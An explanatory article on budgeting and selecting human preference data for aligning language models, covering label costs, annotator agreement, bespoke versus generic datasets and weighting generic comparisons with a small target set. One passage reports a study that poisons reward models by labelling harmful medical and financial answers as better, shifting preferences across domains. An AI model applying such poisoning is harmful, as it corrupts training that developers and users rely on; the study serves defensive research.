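# Choosing which preference data to collect for AI alignment when labels are expensive

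## What is preference data, and why is it expensive?

Preference data record which of two responses to the same prompt someone liked better. Developers of large language models use them for alignment, which means bringing the behaviour of a model that can already produce fluent text closer to what people want. Nobody can write a rule that checks a response for tact, clarity or sound judgement, but most people can read two responses and pick one. Training on these choices is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Careful choices cost money, so a developer with a fixed annotation budget (a limit on money or on the number of labels) has to decide which preference data to collect.

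Preference data is bought as comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks the better response. Suppose a pharmacy chain is building an assistant, and a customer asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Response A is "Yes, that's fine." Response B explains that ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril and strain the kidneys, suggests paracetamol, and advises the customer to ask the pharmacist. The annotator picks B, and that choice is the label. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) gives dataset sizes from 10,000 to 300,000 comparisons.

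### From labels to a trained model

Developers use the labels in two ways. In the older one, they first train a reward model, which learns from the comparisons to give any response a numerical score. They then train the policy (the field's word for the language model they want to align) to produce responses that score well.

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two are connected. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers one response is a logistic function of the difference in scores. With r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x:

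$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If response B in the pharmacy example scores 2.0 and response A scores 1.0, the margin (the difference in score) is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that roughly 73 in 100 annotators would choose B. Scores of 7 and 6 would give the same prediction, because only the margin enters the formula. With a margin of 0, the prediction is 50 in 100, and with a margin of 3, it is about 95 in 100.

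Training looks for scores that make the recorded labels likely. Writing y_w for the response that won and y_l for the one that lost, the reward model minimises

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

At the scores above, the comparison adds about 0.31 to the loss if the annotator chose B and about 1.31 if the annotator chose A. The loss is also nearly three times as steep with respect to the margin when the label is A, because that label contradicts the model's prediction.

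Once the reward model exists, the developer adjusts the policy. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, write the standard objective as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r_\phi(x,y) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \,\big]$$

Here π_θ is the policy and r_φ is the reward model. The second term penalizes how far the policy drifts from a reference model π_ref, typically the policy before this stage of training, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without a penalty like this, the policy can learn to produce odd responses that the reward model overrates.

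The other route is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Roughly, DPO makes the winning response more probable relative to the losing one, measuring both probabilities against the reference model's. This is ordinary supervised learning, which takes less compute but needs the same labels.

Melikidze and colleagues point out that both routes normally treat the dataset as fixed. Datasets also differ in whose responses the annotators compared. On-policy data use responses that the current version of the policy generated. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) sampled pairs of responses from a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and then trained that same model, so their data were on-policy at the start. Such data become outdated as training changes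 the model. Most public datasets contain responses from other models or from people on internet forums. On-policy labels apply to the mistakes the policy actually makes, but the developer has to keep buying them, whereas anyone can reuse a fixed dataset for free.

A judge model is a language model or reward model that labels comparisons or evaluates results in place of people. Judge models also produce the most common measure of success, the win rate, which is the share of test prompts on which the judge picks the trained model's response over a reference response. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), for example, used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b as the judge on 2,048 test samples, and randomised the order of the two responses because judges can favour one position. Judges also sometimes disagree with people. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which concerns dialogue with people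 who have dementia, the judge model matched the majority of three human raters on 81.3 percent of 400 comparisons. At that level of agreement, a difference of a point or two in win rate could as easily come from the judge's biases as from anything people would notice.

### What a label costs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025), which introduces a family of open reward models, gives a cost estimate at the low end, $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison. Each comparison took an annotator between 10 seconds and 5 minutes, and fewer than 20 trained annotators produced roughly 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months. An outside buyer might well pay more, because some of the annotators were unpaid co-authors and language models had already checked many of the factual comparisons. *Human or Synthetic?* estimates that commissioning general human preference data costs $1.30 to $1.55 per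 comparison, against a cent or two when models write and label everything.

Annotators spend most of their time reading. CH-Wang and colleagues found that annotators took 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question about a document. When the annotators also marked the passages they liked and disliked and gave reasons, the time rose only to 455 seconds.

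Those minutes cost much more when the comparison requires expertise. Anyone can say which answer about ibuprofen is friendlier, but judging which one is right takes training. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that in October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI laboratories, listed an average of $86 an hour on its website. These rates cover all kinds of AI training work, much of it grading against detailed criteria. At $86 an hour, the seven-minute comparison above would cost about $10.

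Prices for expert comparisons are harder to find, and the best available comes from law. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers compare pieces of legal work written by a language model, at a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison. The researchers valued the time at $125 an hour for lawyers who came through a data company and $1,000 an hour for those at large law firms, or about $4 and $32 a label. Many of the lawyers worked for free, so these are estimated values rather than actual payments. In *ProMedical* (2026), ten licensed physicians received $4 per comparison, but each comparison took about half an hour because they also checked the responses against a fine-grained list of criteria. That is $8 an hour, a fiftieth of the advertised rate for attorneys. A price per label therefore means little unless we also know how long the label took and which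 labour market the annotators came from.

Labeling also requires work beyond choosing between responses, including defining what "better" means. Liu and colleagues gave each comparison a task category, a note on how objective and how controversial it was, a list of the qualities a good response would have, and a guideline for that particular prompt. Language models drafted these notes and people corrected them. Annotators had to check factual claims by searching the web and have a model run any code. They could consult a model but had to make the decision themselves. Instructions can also bias the result. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies whether people like responses that draw on what an assistant remembers about them, so its instructions avoided suggesting that more personal responses were better.

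Quality checks add to the expense because they take time and lead to some labels being discarded. In the same study, the researchers threw out 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete responses, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Paying for all 972 would have raised the price per usable label by 18 percent. The physicians' project brought in a third, senior doctor whenever two disagreed.

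### How often annotators agree

Even careful annotators often disagree. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024), Melo, Tigas and colleagues put typical agreement at 60 to 75 percent, citing older datasets. Shen and colleagues cite 76 percent for summaries and 73 percent for general instructions. Two annotators choosing at random between two responses would agree 50 percent of the time, so 60 percent is not far above chance.

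Agreement is no higher in newer studies. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study matched the majority choice of the other lawyers 66.2 percent of the time, though they generally saw different versions of the documents. Pairs of annotators in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) agreed 56 percent of the time on the persuasiveness of arguments, which is a subjective judgment. People are also inconsistent over time. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their comparisons after three days, they preferred the same response in 68 percent of 75 cases. The figure was 73.9 percent where they had first called one response much better and 58.6 percent where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but as one would expect, labels were less reliable when the choice was close.

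A rough calculation shows what this does to the value of a label. Suppose each annotator, independently, picks the response that most people prefer with probability q. Two annotators then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 60 percent implies that q is about 0.72, and agreement of 75 percent that it is about 0.85. If either response is equally likely to be the better one, an infallible label carries one bit of information. A label with q = 0.72 carries about 0.15 bits and one with q = 0.85 about 0.40, so at the same price the buyer gets more than two and a half times as much from the second task. Taking the majority of three votes lifts 0.72 only to 0.81, for three times the money. (Real datasets mix obvious comparisons with near ties, so a single q is a simplification.)

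Reward models tolerate such errors fairly well. Shen and colleagues flipped 30 percent of the labels in four public datasets at random and trained four models on each. In 14 of the 16 cases the reward model kept at least 88 percent of its peak accuracy, and in the worst case it kept 79 percent. The Bradley–Terry model helps explain this. With 30 percent of labels flipped, the 73 percent chance in the pharmacy example becomes 59 percent. B still scores higher, but the margin that fits the labels shrinks from 1 to about 0.37. The probabilities predicted by Shen and colleagues' models also moved towards one half. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, but the policy also learns from the size of the scores, so I would not treat these results as a reason to buy sloppy labels.

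Random flips are also the mildest kind of error. If annotators share a habit, such as favouring longer answers, extra votes will not correct it. Yang and colleagues tested for this by having lawyers judge 300 further comparisons in which the weaker document was now the longer one. Under a simplifying assumption about how length affects choices, about 66 percent of the original above-chance preference for the better documents was associated with length. They caution that thorough legal work may need more words. Extra votes do not remove real differences in taste either, so researchers distinguish these from epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove.

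### What the developer has to decide

A budget of $50,000 buys 100,000 labels at 50 cents each, 12,500 at $4, or about 1,560 at $32. Choosing which labels to collect matters more when the budget buys fewer of them.

The broadest decision is which applications get their own data. Shen and colleagues write that each application would ideally have a custom dataset, carefully labelled by several annotators, but that in practice developers keep reusing a few public datasets. Those public datasets are generic data, meaning preference data collected for general use and covering many kinds of prompt. Bespoke data are collected for one application, with its own prompts, labelling instructions and often its own annotators. The pharmacy chain could train on a generic dataset in which drug questions are rare, or pay pharmacists to label its own customers' questions under instructions that put caution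 first. If it also wants an assistant for its warehouse staff, the two projects compete for the same money.

Within an application, the developer chooses the prompts, which may be everyday questions or the rare ones where a bad answer does harm, and then two responses to each. Choosing the responses can itself use up labels. Melikidze and colleagues generated candidate responses from 30 open models and counted how many of them a judge must evaluate per prompt under each pairing method. Random pairing requires two, and the method behind UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset, requires four. Finding the best and worst candidates requires all 30. Pairing a large model's response with a small model's requires none, because the large model is assumed to win.

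The value of a label depends partly on who provides it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) discusses an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that gives each annotator j a reliability parameter β_j. This parameter usually multiplies the margin, which is the difference between the two responses' scores, so the chance of choosing the higher-scoring response is σ(β_j × margin). At a margin of 1, an annotator with β = 2 picks that response 88 percent of the time, and one with β = 0.5 picks it only 62 percent of the time. The same comparison is therefore worth more when a more reliable annotator labels it, and the developer has to weigh that against what each annotator charges.

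Finally, the developer must decide how many labels to buy, and whether to get one label on each of many comparisons or several on each of fewer. Doubling the dataset costs as much as all the labels already bought, and Shen and colleagues cite an estimate from early work on summaries that doing so raised the reward model's accuracy by 1.1 percent.

All of these decisions come before the annotator sees anything. Melo and colleagues study methods that start with a pool of prompts, each with two responses and no label, and pick the next batch for people to label. Active selection picks the batch using a model's current state. Random selection, its baseline, draws comparisons uniformly from the same pool.

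Papers on "data selection" cover both choosing which comparisons to label and filtering comparisons that already have labels. Liu and colleagues filtered 40 million labelled comparisons, nearly all from public datasets with model-written text, using reward models and judge models to keep or correct 26 million. This produced a smaller, better training set, but somebody had already paid for the original labels, and the team bought new human labels to guide the filter. Only selection before labelling can reduce the annotation bill. Experiments on it often use datasets that already have labels and reveal each label only when the method selects that comparison. Melo and colleagues did this so that they could work with real human choices. The saving is hypothetical, but a buyer with an unlabelled pool could follow the same procedure.

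## When does data collected for one application beat a generic dataset?

Shen and colleagues, who consider a custom dataset for each application ideal, also tried to measure what makes one preference dataset better than another. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets. HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, contains human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. UltraFeedback covers general instructions, with labels from GPT-4. LMSYS contains votes from visitors to a website that shows two chatbots' answers side by side. SafeRLHF records which of two responses to a risky prompt is safer. The reward models are now old, so the direction of the results matters more than the exact numbers.

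In the study, more training data improved each reward model's performance on held-out comparisons from its own dataset, though larger models gained less from each doubling of the data. Models trained on SafeRLHF gained the most, at 2.4 to 4.7 percent per doubling. On RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, extra data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. The choice of dataset mattered more than its size. At every size, UltraFeedback led on chat, HH-RLHF on reasoning and SafeRLHF on safety. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

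They next measured the tolerance of wrong labels described earlier. Accuracy did not drop much until they had flipped 30 to 40 percent of the labels, and the same was true on RewardBench. Flipping 30 percent of UltraFeedback's labels reduced the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes from 0.183 to 0.086.

Finally, they measured how similar the two responses in each comparison were, using a small model that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. HH-RLHF had many more near-duplicates than UltraFeedback. Training only on the less similar pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more. (This is similarity of content, which is not the same as closeness in quality.)

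These results suggest that relevance can matter more than size, but they don't test data collected for one application. SafeRLHF is a public dataset for general safety research, and RewardBench doesn't represent the users of any particular product. The datasets also differ in more than relevance. HH-RLHF already has many safety examples. The version used in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) has about 42,000 comparisons on harmlessness and 115,000 on helpfulness. At that ratio, 140,000 examples would include more than 37,000 about safety, yet 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF still did better. Cleaner labels or a clearer definition of "safer" may explain part of the gap.

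### What "bespoke" can mean

Data collected for one application can differ from a generic dataset in its prompts, labelling criteria and annotators, but a developer doesn't have to change all three. The pharmacy chain, for instance, could hire pharmacists to label generic prompts, or just give its existing annotators new instructions.

*A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one dataset that varies the field and another that varies the users. The Domain-Specific Preference dataset adds answers aimed at different fields, such as academia or entertainment, to a general collection of instructions, so the prompts stay the same while what counts as a good answer changes. PRISM contains 8,011 live conversations between chatbots and 1,500 users in 75 countries.

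Collecting data for one application can mean changing the prompts, the criteria or the annotators, and these changes cost very different amounts. A company with a working product already has prompts in its logs. New criteria require someone to write and test instructions. Expert annotators usually cost the most, and they charge for every label. If most of the benefit comes from the prompts, a pharmacy chain can send its customers' questions to ordinary annotators and save the pharmacists for the questions that need them.

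### How much do the prompts matter?

The most careful evidence on this comes from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, on preference data from one domain and tested them on another. They did this for three tasks:

- **Summarisation:** from informal Reddit posts to news articles.
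- **Question answering:** from a Reddit forum for engineers to one for cooks.
- **Safety:** from prompts about cybercrime to prompts about violence and physical harm.

They then tried training on the target domain, using synthetic labels to imitate a developer with no labels there. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote new responses to the target prompts, and the researchers counted each as better than the dataset's original response. For summaries and answers, the judge model GPT-5-nano compared the trained model's output with a human-written reference.

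The table gives win rates in percent for Llama-3.1-8B on summarisation. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good responses. KTO trains it on individual responses marked good or bad, and ORPO combines imitation and preference learning in one step. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt from the policy and reinforces those that a reward model scores above the group's average.

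| Training method | Reddit data, tested on Reddit | Reddit data, tested on news | Synthetic news data, tested on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.6 | 36.1 | 83.4 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 78.5 |
| KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 83.0 |
| ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 82.4 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 80.2 |

The choice of data made more difference than the choice of algorithm. DPO did best on Reddit posts but lost 32 points on news, while GRPO lost fewer than 4. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, did better on news (59.7) than on Reddit (44.3), which the researchers attribute partly to the model forgetting what it had learned about Reddit. When trained on news data, all five methods in the table reached 78 to 84 percent.

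Some of this gain could come from the larger model's better writing. To check, Karouzos and colleagues had the same model write synthetic data for the Reddit posts too. DPO's win rate on news was 58.1 percent with the original Reddit data, 62.9 percent with synthetic Reddit data, and 78.5 percent with synthetic news data. So about 5 of the 20 points came from the better writing and about 15 from using news articles. A tenth of the synthetic news data worked almost as well as all of it, at 77.1 percent.

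The test somewhat favours the synthetic news data, because DPO's training pairs marked the original news summaries as rejected, and the judge then compared the model's output with summaries of the same kind. However, supervised fine-tuning doesn't use the rejected responses, and it gained even more, so this advantage can't be the main explanation.

More seriously, the win rates didn't reflect a loss of variety. About 10 percent of the summaries from models trained on synthetic news opened with "The article discusses" and went on to what "the author" argues or advises, compared with about 0.2 percent of the human summaries. The judge didn't penalise this pattern, because each summary was fine on its own.

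When the researchers read the answers that models trained on the engineering forum gave to cooking questions, many sounded like an engineer's. Asked why cooks put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey, one model explained how the vegetables stop fat from running off, smoking and starting a fire in the oven. The judge had accepted such answers as helpful, and the models had won about as often on cooking questions as on engineering ones, so question answering had seemed to need no data collected for each application.

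When the judge was then told to penalise answers in the wrong style for a cooking forum, the DPO model trained on engineering data fell from 61.5 to 57.6 percent, while the one trained on synthetic cooking data rose from 75.5 to 79.0. This widened the gap from 14 points to 21. Human annotators had agreed with the original judge 62 to 80 percent of the time, but they didn't need to know anything about cooking and may well have missed the style errors too. A pharmacy chain that tests its assistant with a general-purpose judge could miss similar errors and conclude that generic data are good enough.

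*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains that the labels in this dataset come from Reddit votes. A later comment counts as the better answer if it gets a higher score than an earlier one. Moving from the engineering forum to the cooking forum therefore changes the voters as well as the prompts, and the new voters have their own idea of a good answer.

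The safety results look like another failure to transfer, but I think the labelling criterion is the likelier culprit.

The researchers scored safety as the share of responses that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag. With GRPO and a reward model trained on human labels for cybercrime, Llama-3.1-8B scored 39.5 percent on prompts about violence and only 43.9 percent on cybercrime. With synthetic labels for violence, it scored 95.6 percent on violence and 99.8 percent on cybercrime. The human annotators had marked the safer of two responses, but both could be unsafe. The larger model that wrote the synthetic responses was told to refuse anything harmful and offer a safe alternative, so its responses were better examples to learn from.

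Specialised data can also make a model worse at other tasks. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained the same models with DPO on five public datasets, keeping all other settings fixed. The dataset that contains only programming tasks raised their Llama model's score on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, from 57.9 to 70.7 percent, while TuluDPO, the best of the broad datasets, raised it to 67.2. But the code-only data cut the model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1 percent, while TuluDPO raised it to 57.9. A Qwen model showed no such drop, so the damage depends on the starting model.

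Better generic data can also close much of the gap. Djuhera and colleagues built a mixture from all five datasets that was 30 percent smaller than TuluDPO. Their Llama model trained on it scored 69.1 percent on HumanEval, within two points of the code-only result, and had the best average across all 14 tests. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a similar result for reward models. One data source helped more with safety and another with factual accuracy, but combining them gave the best average for every base model. A developer should therefore compare bespoke data with a good generic mixture, not just with the most popular public dataset.

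### When users want something different

New criteria matter most when a response that suits one user would be wrong for another. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested reward models on such cases. For each of 1,097 tasks, they had language models write four responses that differed in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. They then wrote a separate prompt to suit each response. For a question about armed robbery, they wrote one prompt for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use with teenagers at a community safety workshop.

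The best of 24 reward models picked the right response out of four 49.27 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. On pairs, the best score was 69.97 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That pairwise score came from a model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, trained on 26 million filtered comparisons, so even that much generic data had not solved the problem. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed this model's ranking of the four responses in about 42 percent of cases.

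RMGAP doesn't show that bespoke data would do better, because Zhou and Li did not train any models on it. Language models wrote all the responses and the tailored prompts, and the preferences concern only style. The prompts also make clear what the user wants. If a pharmacy can write "recommend a pharmacist whenever two drugs interact" into the prompt, a reward model that follows instructions better might be enough. The case for bespoke labels is stronger when experts can recognise a good answer but can't fully explain what makes it good.

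Creative writing is a good example. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of texts after removing differences in grammar, factual accuracy and length. Standard reward models chose the text that people preferred only 52.7 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Generative reward models that reasoned before choosing did much better, so the type of model matters as well as its training data.

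In *LitBench* (2025), reward models trained on 43,827 comparisons of Reddit stories agreed with human preferences 78 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The five-point gain is useful but modest for almost 44,000 labels, and much stronger judges have come out since. At $1.30 a label, the low end of the estimate for general human data, a similar dataset would cost about $57,000.

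There is less evidence on changing the annotators. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict what individual users want, and even the best model scored below 76 percent in every domain. This shows that general preferences predict individual ones poorly, but it doesn't measure how much the pharmacy chain would gain by paying pharmacists to label the same comparisons under the same instructions. To find out, the chain would need to give one batch to both groups of annotators and train a model on each set of labels.

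### Are there any direct tests?

No published experiment seems to compare human preference data collected for a real application with generic data of the same size or cost. The closest substitute is to train reward models on several existing datasets and test each model on all of them.

Le and colleagues did this with three datasets on helpfulness and three on harmlessness. They mainly studied training strong models on a weaker model's labels, but they also trained models on the original labels for comparison. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the Llama-3.1-8B models trained on the original labels.

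| Test set | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other two datasets |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 67.8 and 71.3 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6 | 61.0 and 64.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 77.3 | 71.5 and 73.5 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5 | 64.9 and 70.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 89.3 | 92.6 and 96.5 |
| RAIL | 91.1 | 81.2 and 90.2 |

On five of the six tests, the most accurate reward model was the one trained on data from the same dataset as the test, and the pattern was the same for a Qwen model. Across both models, the average advantage was 5.2 points. Dataset size doesn't explain the advantage, since HelpSteer3 has less than a sixth as many comparisons as Anthropic Helpful, yet it produced a reward model almost 12 points more accurate on the HelpSteer3 test.

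PKU-SafeRLHF is the exception. Models trained on either of the other harmlessness datasets did better on the PKU-SafeRLHF test than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself, even though one of those datasets, RAIL, has less than a third as many comparisons. Data from the same source as the application is therefore not always the best data to train on.

These figures probably overstate what a developer would gain. The training and test comparisons in each dataset share the same annotators, instructions and sources of responses, so a model can score well partly by learning the dataset's quirks rather than what people want. Le and colleagues also point out that the prompts, responses and labelling rules all change at once, so the results can't show which matters most.

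Studies of real or specialised applications tend to leave out the comparison a buyer needs, between data collected for the application and generic data. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) describes a private dataset for Taobao Live, a livestream shopping service, with four labelling criteria of its own. Training on a well-chosen 30 percent of it gave better results than training on all of it (a win score of 1.43 against 1.33), but the paper did not test generic data. *BridgeAlign* (2026) generated preference data for the humanities and social sciences, and the resulting model beat two baselines from outside the field. Those baselines differed in method as well as data, so the field alone may not explain the result.

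A fair test would also have to account for the fact that public datasets are free. Suppose the pharmacy chain has $20,000. At the $4 per comparison that physicians received in one project, it could buy 5,000 expert labels. At $1.30 to $1.55, it could buy roughly 13,000 to 15,000 general ones. But it can use a public dataset in either case, so the useful comparison is between three models: one trained on public data alone, one that adds the expert labels, and one that adds the general labels. Pharmacists who did not work on the training data should then judge the results. (How best to combine a small dataset with a large one is a separate problem.)

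The answer might also change with the model. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) estimated how individual comparisons affect a model's performance and found that a comparison that helps one model can harm another. If the pharmacy chain switches to a new base model, some of its old labels may be less useful.

### Can narrow data change behaviour elsewhere?

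A small dataset from one domain can change how a reward model scores answers in many others. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained two Skywork reward models, each on 1,000 comparisons about either medicine or personal finance, and deliberately labelled the harmful answer as better. In one medical example, a two-year-old has had a first seizure with a fever, and the answer labelled as better tells the parents that there is usually no need to go to the emergency department.

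Before this training, the Llama-based reward model never preferred the harmful answer in 799 test comparisons across eight domains. Afterwards, it preferred the harmful answer 88 percent of the time when trained on medical data and 98 percent when trained on financial data. The model trained on medical data also preferred harmful answers in 97 percent of legal comparisons and 86 percent of career comparisons. The overall score on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, was only a weak warning of this change, falling from 83.8 to 78.5 percent.

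Developers wouldn't buy labels like these, but Puri and Prakash's control experiment is closer to normal practice. They trained the same reward model on 1,000 medical comparisons in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was labeled as better. The model then scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5 percent of all test comparisons and in 22 percent of the medical ones. Puri and Prakash suggest this happened because the polite answers in the training data tended to be less specific, and the harmful answers in the test were the more reassuring ones. A pharmacy that asks annotators to reward a warm tone could have a similar problem.

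The polite data also shrank the average margin between sound and harmful answers from about 37 to 3. When training the policy, dividing every score by ten has the same effect as multiplying the penalty for drifting from the reference model by ten. A developer who adds bespoke data to a reward model may therefore need to adjust that penalty, even if the reward model's accuracy has hardly changed.

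Reward models tolerate random label errors far better than systematic ones. Here every label had the same error, and 1,000 of them were enough to reverse the model's preferences. In a small bespoke dataset, a consistent flaw in the instructions is more dangerous than occasional careless labeling.

The experiment offers limited evidence because language models wrote all the comparisons, both reward models came from one developer, and the researchers did not train a policy with either model. It still suggests an inexpensive check. Before using a reward model trained on its own data, the pharmacy chain could write a few hundred comparisons on neighbouring subjects, such as diet, mental health and insurance, where experts already know which answer is safe. It could then see whether the model's choices have changed.

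## Can a small application dataset adapt a large generic one?

A developer who can't afford a full bespoke dataset can collect a target set, which is a small, carefully labelled set that represents the application, and use it to adapt a generic dataset or a reward model trained on one. The pharmacy chain, for example, could pay pharmacists to label a few hundred or a few thousand of its customers' questions. It could use these labels as training examples, and also to identify which generic comparisons help, decide when to stop training and check whether the result works.

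### Weighting the generic comparisons

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, give every comparison in the generic dataset a weight, and use the target set to find good weights. The reward model then minimises

$$L^{w}(\theta)=\sum_i w_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta)$$

where z_i is a generic comparison, w_i is its weight and ℓ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary training. A weight of 0 removes a comparison, and a weight of 2 makes it count double.

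Write θ(w) for the model that training with weights w produces, and L′ for that model's average loss on the target set. The method starts with every weight at 1 and repeatedly applies

$$w_i \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; w_i-\eta\,\frac{\partial L'(\theta(w))}{\partial w_i}\right)$$

The derivative measures how the target loss would change if the comparison counted slightly more during training, and η scales the adjustment. The weight goes up if extra weight would lower the target loss and goes down, but never below 0, if extra weight would raise it.

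A single step of plain gradient descent, with step size α, shows what determines the sign:

$$\frac{\partial L'}{\partial w_i}=-\alpha\,\nabla L'(\theta_{\text{new}})\cdot\nabla \ell(z_i;\theta_{\text{old}})$$

The product of the two gradients is positive when the generic comparison and the target set push the model's parameters in similar directions. A comparison in which the annotator chose the cautious answer about mixing cleaning products could therefore gain weight in the pharmacy's training data, even though it isn't about drugs. A comparison in which the annotator preferred a confident guess about a dose could lose weight.

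Real training has many steps, and calculating the derivative through all of them takes a lot of computation, so Driss and colleagues usually split the run into ten segments. They train for one segment, calculate the derivative through it, update the weights and move on to the next. After the last segment, they start again from the original model with the new weights. With 155,577 comparisons in batches of 128, a segment is about 120 steps. Some earlier methods calculated the derivative through only one step, which worked much worse here.

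With one weight per comparison, there are as many numbers to fit as comparisons, and new comparisons have no weight at all. The researchers therefore also tried predicting each weight from the text:

$$w_i=\log\big(1+\exp(a\cdot\phi(z_i)+b)\big)$$

Here φ(z_i) is a list of 4,608 numbers representing the meaning of the prompt and the two responses. The method learns only a and b. This formula did about as well as individual weights on a pool of roughly 45,000 comparisons.

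Weights learned with a reward model of 0.5 billion parameters also improved models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters without recalculation. A formula learned on 50,000 comparisons also brought improvements when the researchers applied it to a pool more than three times as large. A developer can therefore save computation by learning the weights with a small model, though even the largest model in these tests is small by current standards.

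### How much did weighting help?

The generic pool was 155,577 human comparisons from Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. Driss and colleagues tried to adapt it to two target sets:

- **STEM** has 6,796 comparisons on science, mathematics and code. Some labels came from annotators with a relevant degree or software experience, and others from checking which mathematical solution was correct.
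- **Expert** has 3,000 comparisons from Arena itself, filtered for sophisticated, specialised prompts.

They kept separate test sets of 6,796 and 547 comparisons, and another 100 for deciding when to stop training.

On the STEM test, weighting reached a loss of 0.578, 15 percent lower than with unweighted training. The best alternative, TRAK, reached 0.619. It estimates how much each comparison helps on the target set and discards the least helpful ones.

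A model that always predicts 50 percent has a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model, at about 0.68, had learned almost nothing useful about STEM preferences. The improvement raised the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct label from about 51 percent to 56 percent. This is a real gain, but it doesn't make the model reliable for judging technical answers. Loss also penalises overconfidence, so these figures don't translate directly into accuracy.

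Discarding most of the pool hurt performance. TRAK did best when it kept 90 percent of the comparisons. When it kept only 10 percent, its loss rose to 1.023, much worse than guessing. TracIn, another selection method, did even worse at 10 percent. The shorter response had won in 80.6 percent of the comparisons it kept, compared with 40.3 percent in the full pool. A developer who searches a generic dataset for the few comparisons that look most relevant could easily end up with a similar bias.

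Weighting also reduced the influence of comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots, and it made a mixture of human and model labels work better than the human labels alone. But weighting can overfit the target set. With the full Arena pool and the 3,000 Expert labels, the first few updates improved the test loss and later ones made it worse. Overfitting is unsurprising when 3,000 labels determine 155,577 weights, so the researchers needed separate comparisons to decide when to stop.

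The target can also be a ranking instead of a set of comparisons. In another experiment, the researchers chose weights so that the reward model's average scores would rank different chatbots in the same order as human votes did. Across nine tests on chatbots not used in training, the median rank correlation rose from 0.83 without weighting to 0.95 with it. The pharmacy chain could use the same approach if its pharmacists had ranked several versions of the assistant.

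### Why not just train on the target labels?

Expert labels can be used directly as training data. Driss and colleagues compared three ways to combine 33,000 Arena comparisons with between about 1,700 and 6,796 expert STEM labels: adding all the STEM labels to the training data, using all of them to set the weights, and using 250 to set the weights while training on the rest. The third gave the lowest test loss at every budget.

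So the method supplements direct training, and most of the expert labels were still best used as training data. The smallest budget was about 1,700 labels, which would cost $6,800 at $4 each, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a developer with only 500 labels should set aside 250. The paper is also unclear about the fine-tuning baseline, which it describes as training on generic data first and target data second, although the experiment seems to mix the two.

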